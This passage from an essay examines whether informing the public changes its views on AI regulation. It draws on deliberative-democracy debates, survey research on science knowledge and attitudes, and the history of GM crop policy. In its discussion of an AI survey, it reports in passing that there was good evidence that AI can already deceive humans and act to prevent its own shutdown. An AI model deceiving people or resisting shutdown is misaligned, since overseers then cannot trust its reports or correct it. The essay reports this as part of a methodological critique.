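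In *Open Democracy*, Hélène Landemore (2020) goes further than Fishkin and would let randomly chosen citizens make laws. She argues that for this to be legitimate, a majority must authorize the method of selection, such as a lottery, but need not approve each person it selects. She considers this authorization necessary but not sufficient, and she does not base the citizens' authority on their having the same opinions as everyone else. In her reply to critics in the symposium, she added that the system as a whole needs mass referendums. People would then have to understand the lottery well enough to vote on it, but would not have to understand AI.

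Lawmakers chosen by lot would not face re-election, so Landemore looks for other ways to hold them accountable. In ancient Athens, nobody could bribe officials chosen by lot in advance because nobody knew who they would be, and frequent rotation made it harder to build corrupt relationships later. Officials were also examined when they left office. Lawmakers chosen by lot would have no election campaigns for an AI company to fund, but the company could still try to influence the experts and the briefing materials. The legal scholar Ethan Leib suggested in the symposium that citizen lawmakers, like jurors, need outside supervision.

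Landemore's answer would not satisfy Lafont, because voters might approve of the lottery and still have no reason to expect the people it selects to share their priorities on AI.

But Lafont overstates her case when she says that outsiders have no more reason to identify with a panel's majority than with its minority. If 70% of a representative panel supports a rule after deliberating, a person who knows nothing about how she differs from the average would have had roughly a 70% chance of reaching the same view on the panel. Most people do know something about how they differ, and a panel could help them use that knowledge. Suppose that 60 of 100 members start out more worried about an AI disaster, and 40 about losing the benefits of AI. After deliberation, 54 of the first group and 10 of the second support delaying risky models, a majority of 64. An outsider who shares the second group's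 worry should not follow the majority, because only a quarter of the members who started with that worry came to support a delay.

If the panel published its results this way, she could follow the members who started out most like her. That would give her some reason to expect agreement, which is all Lafont requires for deference not to be blind. A committee of experts usually can't offer this, because nobody chose its members to reflect the range of the public's values. So panels can be better guides than experts for people who know little about AI. Lafont's objection still counts against letting a panel decide for people who disagree with it, and against expecting the panel's knowledge to protect a law when the rest of the public has learned nothing.

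Lafont herself would use panels to inform public debate. They could draw attention to new technologies whose risks the public has not yet considered. They could also test the claim that people support a policy only because they don't understand it. For example, large majorities of Americans want independent safety standards for AI, but opponents can say that these supporters have not considered the drawbacks. If a panel studied the drawbacks and still wanted the standards, that objection would be much weaker.

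### Predictions that researchers can test

If deliberation changes people's minds by giving them reasons, participants should change their opinions more than a similar group that only answers the questions twice. Their changes should be related to what they learned, and separate panels with the same materials should move in roughly the same direction. Replacing the experts with equally qualified ones should not reverse the result, because a reversal would mean that the result mainly reflected the organizers' choice of experts.

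If the proxy claim is right, outsiders should be more willing to accept a decision when they learn that a panel supported it, including some who dislike the decision. If only people who already agreed with the decision accepted it, that would not be evidence of trust. Researchers can test this by randomly varying what they tell people about a panel's role. In *Scaling up*, Germann and colleagues (2022) also varied whether the final decision followed the panel's advice.

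Ballangé (2025), in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis*, argues that mini-publics rely on confidence in the wider political system. If so, a panel on AI would do least to persuade people who already distrust the government, who may also be the most likely to reject its AI laws.

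## Does knowing more change what people want?

Most of the 86% of Americans who want independent safety standards for AI know little about AI and even less about standards. If nearly all of them would still want the standards after a month of study, politicians can act on the poll without much worry. If a third would change their minds, the poll is a poor guide, and the case for informing people, or at least a few hundred of them chosen by lot, is stronger. Lafont would say that people have a right to be given reasons in either case. But much of the practical disagreement about public knowledge depends on what people would want if they knew more.

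### The deficit model

Scientists and governments have often assumed that people resist a technology because they don't understand it, and that information will win them over. Critics call this assumption the deficit model. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues explain in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008) that it drew support from 1980s research showing that Europeans and Americans knew few textbook facts about science. Scientists at the time worried that growing public suspicion would lead to cuts in research funding.

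People can apply the deficit model to AI in opposite ways. Someone at an AI company may think the public fears AI because people learned about it from films, while a safety campaigner may think the public would demand much stricter rules if people knew what the newest models can do. Most scientists agree that approved GM foods are safe to eat, so it is fairly clear which way the facts should move opinion about their safety. AI experts disagree about the size of the risk, so it is much less clear which way knowing more about AI should move anyone's opinion.

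### A small correlation in forty countries

Allum and colleagues tested the model on the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, from 1989 onward. Respondents had answered true-or-false questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and given their opinions of science or particular technologies. The researchers estimated how strongly knowledge correlated with favorable attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education, and averaged 499 such estimates.

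The average was 0.08. This means that someone whose knowledge is one standard deviation above the average (higher than about 84% of people) would typically be 0.08 standard deviations more favorable than average. To see how small that is, take two people of the same age, sex and education. If we treat 0.08 as a correlation and assume that both scores follow bell curves, the person who knows more will also be the more favorable one with probability

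1/2 + arcsin(0.08)/π ≈ 52.5%.

Tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The correlation between knowledge and opinion is small but probably real. When the researchers added 200 imaginary results of zero to allow for surveys they might have missed, the average correlation fell only to 0.05. The average may also be an underestimate, because measurement error lowers correlations, as in Annenberg's repeated surveys. If error accounted for half the variation in quiz scores and half the variation in measured opinions, a true correlation of 0.16 would appear as 0.08. Controlling for education could also hide some of the effect, since people learn much of their science at school. But none of these corrections would make knowledge a major influence on opinion.

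The average also hides differences between topics. The table shows the expected effect for each combination of knowledge and attitude, calculated by adding the coefficients in Allum and colleagues' statistical model.

| Attitude toward | General science knowledge | Knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Genetic medicine | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear power | 0.12 | No data |
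| GM food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The figures for genetic medicine are rough. For GM food, the researchers treat the effect of general knowledge as practically zero, while people who know some biology tend to have slightly more favorable views. The researchers conclude that knowledge matters more when it concerns the subject itself. If that carries over to AI, scores on a quiz about electrons would predict very little about someone's views on testing advanced models, and scores on a quiz about AI might predict somewhat more.

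The negative figure for environmental science may come partly from the questions. One statement was that science will solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life, and a well-informed person could easily doubt that. A favorable view of a technology is not necessarily a correct one, and this also makes surveys on AI harder to interpret.

*Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 149,014 people in 144 countries, using a 2018 survey. People who knew more about science had more favorable attitudes toward it in every country except Morocco. With controls, the standardized effect was 0.158, close to the earlier estimate of 0.14 for science in general.

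Such consistency is rare in international surveys, but the measure of knowledge was very crude. It combined three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, whether the respondent had understood the definition of science the interviewer had just read out, and whether the respondent had ever heard of a vaccine. Someone who knew almost no science could get full marks. People who like science may also be more likely to say they understood the definition, which would produce a correlation even if knowledge had no effect. Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is poor but expect a better one to show a stronger relationship.

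Neither study was mainly about regulation. Someone can admire science and still want the government to test its products, so even a strong link between knowledge and enthusiasm for science would not show whether informed people want more AI rules or fewer.

### Thinking that you know

What people think they know may affect their opinions as much as what they do know. In a 2019 study, Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it, on scales from 1 to 7. They then rated their own understanding of GM food and took a true-or-false quiz of 15 science questions, five of them about genetics. They could gain up to three points for each right answer and lose up to three for each wrong one, depending on how sure they were.

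Stronger opponents scored lower on the quiz but rated their own understanding higher. Each extra point of opposition went with a quiz score 1.35 points lower, on a scale from −45 to 45, so the most opposed people were expected to score about 8 points below the least opposed. The correlation was about −0.21, which is stronger than most of the effects in the table above but weak enough that many strong opponents must have known more than many supporters.

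Fernbach's team found the same combination of lower scores and higher confidence in an American survey about gene therapy. In a separate study of 1,559 people in the United States, France and Germany, stronger opponents of GM food rated their knowledge higher in all three countries, but scored clearly lower on a genetics quiz only in the United States. The French and German samples may have been too small to show a difference, since stronger opponents scored lower in 20 of 25 countries in an older European survey. The United States may also be unusual, as the only country where Allum and colleagues found a significantly stronger link between knowledge and attitudes than their model predicted.

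The pattern did not hold for climate change. Among another 499 Americans, people who rejected the scientific consensus did not score significantly lower or rate their knowledge significantly higher. Fernbach's team suggest that on such a partisan issue, people adopt the position of their political group whatever they know. When the team divided respondents by politics, liberals and moderates who knew less were further from the consensus, as with GM food, but there was no such relationship among conservatives.

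The results on GM food are discouraging for anyone hoping to inform the public about AI, because people who already feel well informed have little reason to read a leaflet. These results are also a reason not to rely on surveys in which people rate their own knowledge of AI.

### Facts and group loyalties

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues reported something like this in 2009, in an experiment on nanotechnology with more than 1,800 Americans. Most had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Some participants, chosen at random, read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks.

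Kahan's team found that people with different cultural outlooks had similar views of nanotechnology when they were given no information about it. Among those who read information about it, people with individualistic and hierarchical values became more positive, while people with egalitarian and communal values became more negative. The team concluded that people interpreted the same facts through values they already held.

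In 2012 Kahan and colleagues tested the science knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 Americans and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. The best-informed people on each side disagreed the most, though they should have disagreed the least if ignorance were the cause. On average, people with higher scores were slightly less worried.

Later research partly supports this. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in a large American survey that people with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research. But they found little such division over GM food or nanotechnology. So the split over nanotechnology that Kahan's experiment produced had not clearly appeared in the country, perhaps because no party had made an issue of it.

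Kahan's explanation has held up less well. He argued that people who are good at reasoning use that skill to defend their group's beliefs, and he reported an experiment in which Americans with better numerical skills were more biased in interpreting made-up data on gun control. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no clear sign that numerical skill made the bias worse. Some information can also bring opposing groups closer. In 2018 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that liberal and conservative Americans both raised their estimates of the scientific consensus after learning that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change.

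No comparable figure exists for the danger from AI, because experts agree on it far less. But unlike action on climate change, AI regulation has the support of large majorities in both American parties. If knowledge becomes divisive mainly after people see an issue as part of their political identity, it would be better to inform them about AI before the parties take opposite sides. That is a guess based on other technologies, and it could be wrong if politicians later give people a strong reason to reinterpret what they have learned.

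### What better-informed people think about AI

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports a survey that tested what 2,000 American adults knew about AI. It asked whether AI already had each of 16 abilities. The pollster counted "yes" as right for translating text, for example, and wrong for running a successful company. 24% of respondents scored high (at least 12 right), 61% moderate (8 to 11) and 15% low.

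| Opinion | High scorers | Moderate scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Superhuman AI should never be developed, or only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

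People who knew more were more worried about extinction, by a margin far too large to be chance. But they were also more likely to see the value of curing diseases. Part of the difference may be that people who know more about a subject are more willing to give an opinion. The question's wording could have added to the gap, because a "good reason not to develop" AI is easy to misread. Between 22% and 24% of respondents called each of the six listed risks of superhuman AI a bad reason not to develop it. Some may have meant it, but others were probably confused, and people who knew less may have been confused more often.

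The quiz also favored people who were worried about AI. The pollster counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether AI can already deceive humans and whether it can already act to prevent people from shutting it down. There was good evidence for both answers, but someone who assumed the worst about AI would have got them right without knowing that evidence. A respondent with ten right answers on the other questions needed both of these to count as a high scorer rather than a moderate one. The score therefore partly measured concern about AI, which it was supposed to explain.

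The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the survey, campaigns on this issue. It led the open letter calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, according to Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*. It published the survey results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The slides contain at least one apparent mistake, since the percentages of high scorers in the three categories of opinion on expert-level AI add up to 109%. The corresponding figures for superhuman AI, which the table uses, are consistent.

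People who rated their own knowledge highly had different opinions from people who scored well on the quiz. Among those who called themselves advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. The other groups most open to it were people who work in AI (52%) and tech workers, daily users of AI and people with low quiz scores (39% each). Self-described experts still favored regulation overall, and their most popular option was to regulate AI like pharmaceuticals. Some of them may simply have agreed with most of the pollster's proposals.

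In Sweden, too, people who rated their knowledge of AI higher were less alarmed. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that they tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence later, though the relationship was weak. In Fernbach's studies, the people who overrated their knowledge opposed the technology in question, but those who overrate their knowledge of AI may more often be enthusiasts. Some self-described experts do have expertise, though those who work in AI also have a stake in it.

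In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide better evidence on which rules people prefer, from a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. This let them measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

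People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Preferences about who should write the rules and whether the rules should be international were about a quarter as strong. The preference for safety was weaker in India, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Afterward, respondents took a three-question factual test in which they had to identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg classed the 23% who got all three right as having high knowledge. The test measures awareness more than understanding, since a person could pass it by reading headlines, but it does avoid asking people how dangerous AI is.

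People with high knowledge agreed more strongly that AI requires regulation, by 0.26 points on a 7-point scale, after controls for age, education, income and several attitudes. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The knowledgeable group also preferred government rules to company rules more strongly, but its preference for safety over innovation was similar to everyone else's.

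That similarity is some of the best evidence that the public's wish for safety doesn't depend on ignorance. But Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned the analysis in advance, and three easy questions cannot separate the well informed from the slightly informed. In another unplanned comparison, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than people with none of those advantages. They may understand the benefits of innovation better, or expect to receive more of them.

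### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

All these surveys compare people who know more with people who know less, so we can't tell from them what would happen if the second group learned what the first group knows. Sturgis and colleagues point out that people who like science may learn more about it for that reason. Likewise, someone who is afraid of AI may read about it often because of her fear, and so score well on a quiz.

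A third factor can also produce a correlation between two things that don't affect each other. Suppose that interest in technology has a correlation of 0.4 with knowledge of AI and 0.4 with support for AI rules, and that knowledge and support have no other connection. They will still have a correlation of

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16,

which is as large as the effect that Sturgis and colleagues found. Teaching people about AI would then do nothing to their support for rules.

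Several factors could work this way. *Religiosity predicts negative attitudes towards science and lower levels of science literacy* reports that religious people tend to know less science and view it less favorably. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) found in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* that Americans' concern about AI was associated with their trust in science, their experience with chatbots and how far they favored precaution over unrestricted innovation. High scorers in the Bryson Gillette survey were older and more educated than low scorers, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for age or education.

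Awareness of AI rules may have different causes from support for them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which analyzes a 2023 German survey, links awareness of EU regulation to how actively people looked for information. Their support for legal requirements depended much more on their politics and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. If this is right, a campaign to publicize the AI Act could make many more Germans aware of it without changing how much they support it.

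Statistical controls account only for factors researchers have measured, and they can also remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for how risky people thought AI was. If learning about AI makes people more worried, and worry makes them want regulation, that control would hide some of the effect of knowledge.

When Kahan's team gave information about nanotechnology to randomly chosen people, it didn't make them more positive about the technology on average. Earlier polls had found that the few people familiar with nanotechnology were more positive about it, and some researchers had expected support to grow as more people heard of it. That correlation probably arose because people who already liked new technology were the first to read about nanotechnology.

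### Experiments with information

Choosing at random who receives information avoids these problems. In a British experiment published in 2010, Sturgis and two colleagues showed some participants a short, neutral film about genomic science and found little evidence that it changed their attitudes. The film also made less educated people more likely to drop out of the study. They are probably also more likely to stop paying attention to real information campaigns.

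Experiments on AI are still few, and some concern jobs instead of catastrophe. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a jobs experiment that Anil Menon and his coauthor Zhang ran in March 2024. They told three groups of Americans that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people told it was decades away. Menon and Zhang say this challenges the assumption that making the threat feel closer will increase support for regulation or safety nets. The experiment is only weak evidence about the effect of knowledge in general, because people can easily disbelieve a single forecast.

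Messages can have more effect when they are designed to persuade. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about an AI catastrophe all increased support for regulation. The fearful message raised people's estimates of the risk most, but the hopeful one raised support for regulation most, apparently because it also convinced people that regulation could work. This fits the idea that people need to know about the remedy as well as the danger. But these messages appealed to emotion rather than informing people neutrally, and the results don't show what the same people would think after hearing the other side.

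*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is more pessimistic about warnings of extinction. It argues that people react badly to them, and that the many prominent warnings since ChatGPT's release have not clearly increased public interest in AI regulation. But nobody knows how much interest there would have been without them.

People can change their estimates of AI risk after listening to a long discussion of it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk on the subject, which included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and people who had known less beforehand moved further. Afterward, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. This was not a randomized experiment, and the audience had chosen to attend. A group whose median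 estimate was already 50% is unlikely to resemble the public. The published results also concern beliefs about risk, and someone can become more worried about AI without supporting any particular law.

Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a randomized trial in June, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, that comes closer to measuring policy support. They planned to show 1,500 people one of three educational videos, on how technology can replace workers, how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem, and then ask them questions, including some on AI regulation. The registration gives no results. Because the videos are about economics, the trial will reveal little about the effect of learning that AI could be dangerous.

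It may also be too small to detect the kind of effect that the surveys suggest. With about 500 people per video, it would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between two videos of roughly 0.18 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.08, researchers would need about

2 × (2.8/0.08)² = 2,450

people per group. If a short lesson about AI changes opinion by as little as that, most experiments of ordinary size will report that it does nothing. Larger changes may take much more than a video, such as the days of study and argument that members of a citizens' assembly go through.

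## What happened to GM crop policy

Governments made rules for genetically modified (GM) crops while most people knew very little about the crops. GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Some make their own insecticide, and others survive a weedkiller that kills the weeds around them. The United States approved GM crops in the 1990s with little public notice, and American farmers still grow them. The European Union approved a few, stopped in 1998, and has let farmers grow hardly any since.

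### Two uninformed publics

In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing agencies could regulate GM crops under existing laws, so Congress did not have to pass a new one. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it would treat food from GM plants much like any other food and would not require a special label. Farmers began planting GM soybeans on a large scale in 1996. According to the US Department of Agriculture, GM varieties covered 17% of soybean land in 1997, 68% in 2001 and more than 90% in recent years.

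In 2013, most processed food in the United States contained ingredients from GM crops, but shoppers had little way of noticing. William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University surveyed Americans that year and found that only 43% knew supermarkets sold GM food and 26% thought they had ever eaten any.

The approvals also survived bursts of public attention. In 2000, campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products and the manufacturer withdrew StarLink, but the other approvals stood. But legal approval did not guarantee a market. Monsanto stopped selling its insect-resistant potato in 2001, after McDonald's and other big buyers turned it down.

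In Europe, the first GM products caused little trouble. Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* dates the start of the trouble to the late 1990s, when North American soybeans arrived with GM and ordinary beans mixed. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM ingredients. Approvals resumed in 2004, but mostly for imports. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban growing GM crops that the EU has approved, and 17 countries and four regions opted out that year. Only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, still grows in the EU, mainly in Spain.

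The EU also imports millions of tons of GM soybeans a year to feed animals, and the resulting meat and milk need no GM label. Europeans, like Americans, therefore eat food produced with GM crops without much public argument. This fits Culpepper's distinction between noisy and quiet issues, since European restrictions were tight on the crops and foods people could see and loose on animal feed.

### Why the two diverged

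A difference in knowledge is a poor explanation. George Gaskell and colleagues reported in *Science* in 1999 that Europeans did at least as well as Americans on textbook biology questions. Europeans were more likely to believe alarming falsehoods, such as that only GM tomatoes contain genes, but such beliefs can result from opposition as well as cause it. Even a large gap in knowledge would not have mattered much, because knowledge of biology is only weakly related to views of GM food.

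Trust probably mattered more. Gaskell and colleagues found that Americans had much more confidence in their food regulators. British ministers had spent years telling people that beef was safe despite "mad cow disease" (BSE). In March 1996 the government admitted that the disease had probably killed people, and GM soybeans arrived that autumn. In the polls collected in Ipsos' *GM Food*, British opposition to GM food rose from 50% in December 1996 to 58% in June 1998.

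But BSE can't be the whole explanation. More than a million Austrians signed a petition against GM food in 1997, although Austria did not find a case of BSE in its own cattle until 2001. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labeled GM tomato paste in February 1996, a month before the admission about BSE. The paste was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well for a couple of years after that admission.

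The success of the tomato paste suggests that people will accept a GM product if they benefit from it. Most GM crops benefited farmers and seed companies instead. This is a better explanation of why few Europeans defended the crops than of why Europe and the United States diverged, because American shoppers gained no more from GM soybeans than European shoppers did.

Institutions differed a great deal. In the United States, federal agencies could approve a crop without asking the states. In the EU, national governments voted on each one. Larger countries had more votes, and approval needed 62 out of 87. The five governments that made the 1999 declaration were Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, and together they had

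3 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 2 = 30 votes,

which left at most 57 for approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally have approved crops when the governments failed to agree, but it chose not to force the issue. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that the resulting delays broke trade rules. Even then, few crops reached European farms.

Organized interests helped keep both policies in place. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned across Europe, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own brands to avoid losing customers. In the United States, so many farmers had planted GM soybeans by 2001 that a government trying to ban them would have faced opposition from much of the farm lobby. This fits Patashnik's account of how reforms last. Spain also fits, because its farmers adopted GM maize early and the country did not opt out in 2015.

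The United States and the EU differed in trust, voting rules and organized interests, so comparing the two cases can't establish how much each cause contributed. The comparison does show that an uninformed public is compatible with either outcome.

### GM Nation

In 2003 the British government tried to find out what people would think about GM crops if they had a chance to discuss them. It called the exercise *GM Nation?* and promised to take the public's views into account when deciding whether farmers could grow them commercially. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, the official evaluators, describe how the exercise worked in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). They worked unpaid because the organizers had no budget for an evaluation.

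The organizers began in November 2002 with nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them for people with no involvement in the issue. They were meant to let ordinary people, rather than officials or campaigners, decide which questions the debate should cover. The main debate ran from June 3 to July 18, 2003. Anyone could attend the open meetings, which included six large, professionally run events with about 1,000 participants in total, about 40 events typically hosted by local authorities and other big organizations, and more than 600 smaller ones. The organizers estimated that 20,000 people took part. They also received 36,553 responses to a questionnaire with 13 standard questions, which people could fill in on paper or online.

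People who spend an evening discussing GM crops are likely to have strong views already, so the organizers also recruited 77 people with no prior involvement, chosen to reflect a cross-section of the population. They were split into ten groups, and each group met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, they read official materials and anything else they could find, and kept diaries of what they learned. They filled in the questionnaire at the start of each meeting.

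According to the Open University's account, just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances. Members of the ten groups mostly started without a fixed position. They did not want early commercial growing either, but they preferred delaying the technology to abandoning it.

The organizers reported that views in the ten groups hardened over the two weeks. Members became more worried about the risks and very unsure about long-term health effects. They also became more convinced of some benefits, especially medical ones. High scorers in the Bryson Gillette survey on AI had similarly mixed views.

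However, the hardening is weak evidence about the effect of learning. Even a random sample of 77 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the real margin is wider because people who discuss an issue in the same group influence one another's answers. There was no comparison group that answered the questionnaire twice without doing the reading. Members filled in the second questionnaire before their second discussion, so any change in their answers came from the first meeting and two weeks of reading, in a summer when newspapers were covering the debate.

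### What the evaluators found

The evaluators commissioned their own survey, for which the pollster MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003. The public was considerably less hostile to GM than the people who had come to the meetings. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, while 56% agreed that they had mixed feelings. Although 85% thought that not enough was known about long-term effects on health, 56% thought that GM crops could benefit people in developing countries.

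Ipsos, which later acquired MORI, published the results alongside earlier polls.

| | Dec 1996 | June 1998 | Feb 2003 | June 2003 | July–Sept 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support GM food | 31% | 22% | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| Neither | 16% | 15% | 25% | 33% | 39% |
| Oppose | 50% | 58% | 56% | 46% | 36% |
| Don't know or not stated | 3% | 5% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The question changed between 1998 and 2003, so only the last three columns are properly comparable. Over about seven months in 2003, opposition fell by 20 points but support did not rise, as people moved from opposing GM food to having no clear view. The ten groups apparently became more worried during the same summer, which suggests that whatever changed their views was not affecting the wider public.

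The number of questionnaires made the open debate look more authoritative than it was. A random sample of 36,553 people would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but these people had chosen to respond. In a letter to *Nature*, Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend also challenged the organizers' claim that the ten groups confirmed the results of the open meetings. The organizers then put more weight on what the groups showed about how opinions develop.

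Rowe and colleagues found that people enjoyed the large meetings and generally thought them fair and competently run. But the participants were unrepresentative, time was short, and the board in charge had not settled its objectives by the first workshop. Several of the objectives, such as being "innovative", were impossible to measure. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues (2006), in *On evaluating the GM Nation?*, blame a lack of expertise in designing such exercises and tight limits on time and money. According to the Open University, the budget was £500,000, which many thought too small. The government had also set up separate reviews of the science and the economics, so participants discussed the social side of GM crops separately from the evidence on whether the crops were safe or worthwhile.

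### What the government did

In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the government would judge each GM crop separately rather than ban or approve them all. It agreed in principle to let farmers grow one GM maize, under conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape. Large field trials had found fewer weeds, and fewer of the insects that depend on them, in the GM beet and rape than in ordinary beet and rape. The GM maize had done better than ordinary maize. Three weeks after Beckett's statement, Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. Nobody has grown a GM crop commercially in Britain since.

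People who opposed GM crops at the meetings got most of what they wanted, but probably not because they had asked for it. Rowe and colleagues judged that the debate had only a minor influence on the policy and that other concerns had determined it. According to the Open University's account, participants became cynical about the debate's purpose because it had no clear link to the decision. In Schmidt's terms, the government increased participation but neglected the part of the process that connects participation to a decision. Consultations on AI can fail in the same way, as Aaronson and Moreno found in three countries.

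The MORI survey suggests that the public had little trust in the government's regulation of GM food. Only 19% were confident that the British government regulated it adequately, and 79% wanted organizations separate from government to regulate it. Although 81% thought the general public should be involved in decisions about GM food, only 45% wanted to be consulted personally. Just 19% considered themselves well informed about it, so many people wanted the public to have a say on a subject they said they did not know well.

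### Labels in Vermont

The American approvals lasted, but the lack of labels eventually became a separate issue. Hallman's 2013 survey found that 73% of Americans thought the government should require labels on GM food. Only 7% had mentioned GM ingredients when asked earlier, in an open question, what information was missing from food labels. A 2015 survey by the economist Jayson Lusk found that about 80% supported mandatory labels on food containing DNA, which is in nearly all food. Polls like these can show that people like the idea of disclosure without showing that they have thought about it.

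Such support can shrink during a campaign. In September 2012, a University of Southern California/Los Angeles Times poll found that 61% of California voters favored Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food. Opponents, including Monsanto and large food companies, then outspent supporters about five to one and argued in advertisements that the measure was badly written and would raise grocery bills. The measure lost with 48.6% of the vote.

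Vermont's legislature passed a GM labeling law in 2014 that took effect on July 1, 2016. Several large food companies put labels on their products nationwide instead of making separate packages for a state of about 625,000 people. The law had wide public support, but four weeks after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that overrode it. The federal law also required disclosure, but it gave companies until 2022 to comply and let them replace words on the package with a code that shoppers could scan with a phone. State AI laws now also face the threat of being overridden by federal law.

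Vermont's experience allowed Jane Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018) to study how labels affect opinion. They used surveys of more than 7,800 people from 2014 to 2017, who rated their opposition to GM food on a five-point scale. To separate the effect of the labels from national trends, the researchers compared Vermont with the rest of the country:

effect = (Vermont after − Vermont before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

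Opposition to GM food fell in Vermont while it rose elsewhere, and labeling reduced it by an estimated 19%. Many people in the food industry had feared that a label would look like a warning and increase opposition. The study's main weakness is that only Vermont had such a law, so anything else that changed opinion there in those years would look like an effect of labels. But people in other states also saw some of the labels, which would make the estimate too low.

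If labels did reduce opposition, they probably didn't do so by teaching people about genetics, because a typical label said only that a product was partially produced with genetic engineering. Labels may have reassured people that companies were not hiding anything, or made them feel in control because they could now choose another product. People may also have noticed that a labeled product was one they had been eating for years. Kolodinsky and Lusk's result can't separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by asking the same people, before and after labeling, about their knowledge, their trust in food companies and whether they felt able to avoid GM food.

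Europe began requiring labels on GM food in the late 1990s, when the food was still new, but the labels did not ease public concern. British supermarkets mostly responded by removing GM ingredients, so shoppers rarely saw a labeled product and could not get used to one. Disclosure seems to work differently when it gives people a choice they can make calmly than when it is introduced during a public dispute.

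### Which restrictions lasted

Europe's restrictions on the original kind of GM crop have held for 28 years. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food, warns that the industry is gaining ground, but even its *Review 606* says the industry has not managed to roll these restrictions back. Britain could have loosened its rules after leaving the EU, but the UK government's guidance for businesses, *Genetic technologies*, says there has been no notable divergence in how Britain and the EU regulate GM organisms.

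Gene editing, a newer technique, can make small changes to a plant's own DNA, often without adding a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court held that the GM rules covered it. The European Commission proposed a separate law for edited plants in 2023, and the EU adopted it on June 17, 2026. It will apply from July 17, 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the GM rules.

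The law divides the new plants into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that ordinary breeding could also have produced. They are exempt from most GM rules, and only their seed has to be labeled, which informs farmers but not shoppers. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, authorization and full labeling, and countries can still ban farmers from growing them. Lawmakers also excluded from the lighter category plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticide, the traits of the GM crops Europeans had been arguing about since the 1990s.

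The EU kept its restrictions on GM crops, which people had fought over, and relaxed them for genome-edited plants, which fewer people knew about. In a 2019 EU survey, 60% of respondents had heard of GM ingredients in food, but only 21% had heard of genome editing. Lawmakers had a scientific reason to treat the two differently, since many edited plants could have arisen through ordinary breeding. The lack of public attention may also have made the rules easier to relax.

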